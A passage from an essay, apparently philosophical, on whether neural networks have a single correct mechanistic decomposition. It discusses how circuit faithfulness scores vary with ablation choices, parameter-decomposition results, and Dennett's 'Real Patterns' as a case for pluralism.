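Miller and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on the experimenter's choices. They took a published circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2, whose discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the gap between the right name's score and the wrong one's. They kept the circuit the same and varied the test. Ablating connections instead of whole attention heads raised the percentage, in one version to a median well above 100%. Taking the replacement activations from another sentence, instead of averaging over many sentences, lowered it, as did ablating at every position in the text. Some combinations gave results below 0%, which means that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

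The score even depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the network's gap is 10 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 8 and 3. Averaging first gives 5.5 for both the network and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking percentages first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. On the real circuit, taking percentages first also gave much higher scores, and a few individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

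A monist could say that one of these tests is right and the others are mistakes. Miller and colleagues partly agree, since they think that a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections. Otherwise, they see no single correct choice. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another text changes nothing, which places it outside the circuit, but setting them to zero destroys the information, which places it inside. They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define the best circuit, because the ablation also helps define the task.

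This example damages monism less than it seems to, because everyone knows what the connection carries and a single account of the network predicts the results of both ablations. The disagreement is about whether finding the position counts as part of the task.

Later work has added tests without settling on one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments with average activations instead of zeros, because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Makou and colleagues recommend restoring only the connections that the search selected, because restoring others makes a circuit look more accurate than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies circuits in models trained to have mostly zero weights and calls them "by no means maximally faithful". The circuits passed tests with average activations but did much worse in early results on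 a single condition of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

### A decomposition that is mostly faithful

Parameter decomposition avoids one of these choices because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, removing a piece of the weights doesn't require a replacement activation. The researcher still has to decide which pieces to remove, and Bushnaq and colleagues' results for the four-layer language model vary greatly with that decision.

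| What stays in place | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All the pieces, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
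| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

(The altered versions all omit the remainder, the part of each matrix that the pieces leave out.)

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3%. So the pieces that matter at each position, about 2% of those in use, preserve about four fifths of the network's typical probability for the right token, which sounds quite faithful. The same result sounds poor when compared with the network's training, because the original network had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of it. Both descriptions are accurate because the last stages of training improve the loss only slightly, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large share of the training. Even the difference between 2.71 and 2.72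 corresponds to 18% of it.

These figures don't include deliberate attempts to do damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to remove or weaken unimportant pieces, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones. This is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ weighted by $p$, where $p$ is a token's original probability and $q$ is its altered one.

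| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277$, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered network is therefore far worse than this uniform model, even though the search could change only what the decomposition treats as unimportant.

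Bushnaq and colleagues expect to do considerably better than this, but they don't think a decomposition has to survive every possible search. Suppose 1,000 pieces are irrelevant to an input, but half each raise the right token's score by 0.01 and half each lower it by 0.01. Removing all 1,000 changes nothing. Removing each with probability one half typically changes the score by about 0.16. Removing exactly the 500 that raise it lowers the score by 5. A test that counts the last result as a failure would reject a description most people would regard as correct, because the search has combined many small, accidental effects into a large one.

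Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand. They suggest considering which pieces someone might realistically remove, and on which inputs, when studying or editing the model. If damaging combinations are unlikely to come up in that work, the lack of complete robustness may not matter. They admit that the supposedly inactive pieces are slightly involved in computing the output, so a short description that omits them is not completely faithful. They call it "mostly" faithful and think the gain in brevity usually justifies the loss of accuracy.

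A monist can accept most of this. Practical needs determine how much error is tolerable, but they don't change the errors, so two researchers with different needs can agree on every number in both tables. But practical needs also determine which removals and inputs count, and this is a more serious problem for the monist. Choosing them amounts to choosing $P$ in the formula from Geiger and colleagues, and a different $P$ can rank a different decomposition first.

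### Winners, ties and trade-offs

If decompositions were compared on faithfulness alone, the entire network would always rank first, because it is perfectly faithful to itself. A useful comparison must therefore also consider length, and it has three possible outcomes.

*One decomposition scores highest.* If one decomposition is more accurate than every rival of the same length, monism survives in a graded form, provided the lead holds under different reasonable measures. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders. When each method was trained in its usual way, theirs lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts, under all three of their ways of counting parts. The lead disappeared when they gave the methods matching training objectives, although the transcoders did worse than their decomposition when the test differed from the training objective.

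Alice's and Bob's readings of the three-neuron XOR network both predict the output correctly for every setting of the neurons to 0 or 1. They tie with perfect scores on any measure based on those predictions, so the monist faces this problem whether or not faithfulness comes in degrees. A tie between two circuits that are each 95% accurate is weaker evidence for pluralism, because the circuits may make different mistakes and a finer test could distinguish them.

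*Several decompositions trade accuracy against length.* Makou and colleagues tried eleven settings for how readily their search would discard connections, and kept those for which no other setting gave a circuit both smaller and closer to the model's predictions. Moving to a neighbouring setting changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three. They had to pick one setting for each model, and a model's weights don't determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit.

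A trade-off doesn't refute monism by itself, since the short descriptions might be summaries of the long ones. This would be likely if a compressed description that retains only the most important behaviour isolates the network's core mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) discusses this conjecture, but calls it a hope and doesn't rely on it in any proof. If the conjecture is false, a shorter description might have quite different parts from a longer one.

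### Summaries and rivals

A coarse decomposition is nested in a finer one if each of its parts is a group of the finer one's parts, possibly with some detail left out. The results with importance cut-offs of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 are nested, because every piece above one cut-off is also above any lower one. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to develop this into a single decomposition that people could read at any resolution, from a rough sketch to a complete account. People reading it at different resolutions would not disagree about what the parts are.

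Geiger and colleagues show how to build such a series of causal models. Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad y = \tfrac12(h_1+h_2+h_3).$$

1. Leave out $h_3$, and let the output depend directly on $a$ and $b$ instead.
2. Merge $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one variable that holds both numbers.
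3. Keep only one fact about that variable, whether $a$ is at least as large as $b$. The model then outputs $a$ if it is and $b$ if it isn't.

They prove that every constructive alignment map combines these three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables and merging values. They present all three steps as exact, but the last one is exact only if nobody intervenes on the merged variable. Suppose the inputs are 5 and 2, and a researcher sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ to their values for the inputs 2 and 5, which are 0 and 3. The network still outputs 5, since ½(0 + 3 + 7) = 5, but the shortest model outputs 2. That model is therefore less faithful than the others. It still summarizes the same mechanism, so a monist can accept the whole series as one decomposition at several levels of detail.

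Cross-cutting descriptions are different. Suppose the inputs to the network that copies two numbers all have length 1, half of them lie on the axes and half on the diagonals, and a description may use only one rank-one piece per input. A description that uses the horizontal and vertical pieces is exact for inputs on the axes, but its output is off by a distance of 0.71 for inputs on the diagonals. A description that uses the two diagonal pieces makes errors of the same size, but on the axes instead. The two descriptions are equally short and equally accurate, and neither is a summary of the other. If both are as faithful as a description of this length can be, graded monism is false for descriptions of this length.

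### Dennett's two observers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known defence of this kind of plurality in *Real Patterns* (1991), a paper mainly about whether beliefs are real. He begins with pictures, each made of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer if there are few exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

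Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so his pattern is more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Both make money. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong, because simplicity and accuracy are both worth having. This need not worry a monist, since Brown's pattern is Jones's with more detail added.

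Dennett's later example is harder to accommodate. Jones and Brown now attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They agree on most of what she will do but sometimes differ, for instance on whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and their successes follow no pattern that either could use to improve. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" here, with no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. He adds in a footnote that two people might agree exactly on what a device will do, but describe it as two different Turing machines that make their errors on different occasions. He holds that there is no answer to which machine it really is.

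*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to language models. It argues that the structures linguists describe can be real in a neural network even if no circuit corresponds to them, and expresses doubt that interpretability research will give clear answers about which algorithms are real.

A realist can answer by asking where the errors come from. Dennett attributes one version of this answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a pattern seen through noise is real only if a hidden process produces it cleanly and something else adds the noise. The program that printed Dennett's pictures worked this way. Dennett objects that order can also emerge from many small causes, and he produces similar bars by scattering dots around five positions and then sharpening the edges. The general problem is an old one in the philosophy of science. McAllister notes that data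 contain many patterns, and criticises the philosophers Bogen and Woodward for having no coherent account of which patterns are evidence of a real phenomenon.

Researchers can inspect a neural network's hidden process, so they can trace the errors of two rival descriptions back to the weights. Olah's transcoder, for instance, had an extra entry for a repeated input, and it made wrong predictions about small changes near that input. The layer's own two neurons per number explain why those predictions fail, whereas the extra entry explains nothing about the neurons. This asymmetry is a good reason to say that one description gives the mechanism and the other only a useful pattern. Dennett grants that a close enough look at what happens just before Ella acts would favour one observer. He doesn't think this refutes the other, because looking that closely means replacing talk of beliefs with talk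 of physical detail. But someone who wants to know how a network produces its outputs has no reason to avoid that detail.

This answer works when one description explains the other's errors. In the copying network, the weights explain both sets of errors equally well, because the network copies every direction and each description leaves one out. The realist then has to say that neither short description gives the network's parts and the correct account is the undivided matrix. This preserves monism with little loss when the matrix has four entries. But if a language model's weights also explained the errors of rival short descriptions equally well, the only decomposition left for a realist to defend might be too long to explain anything.
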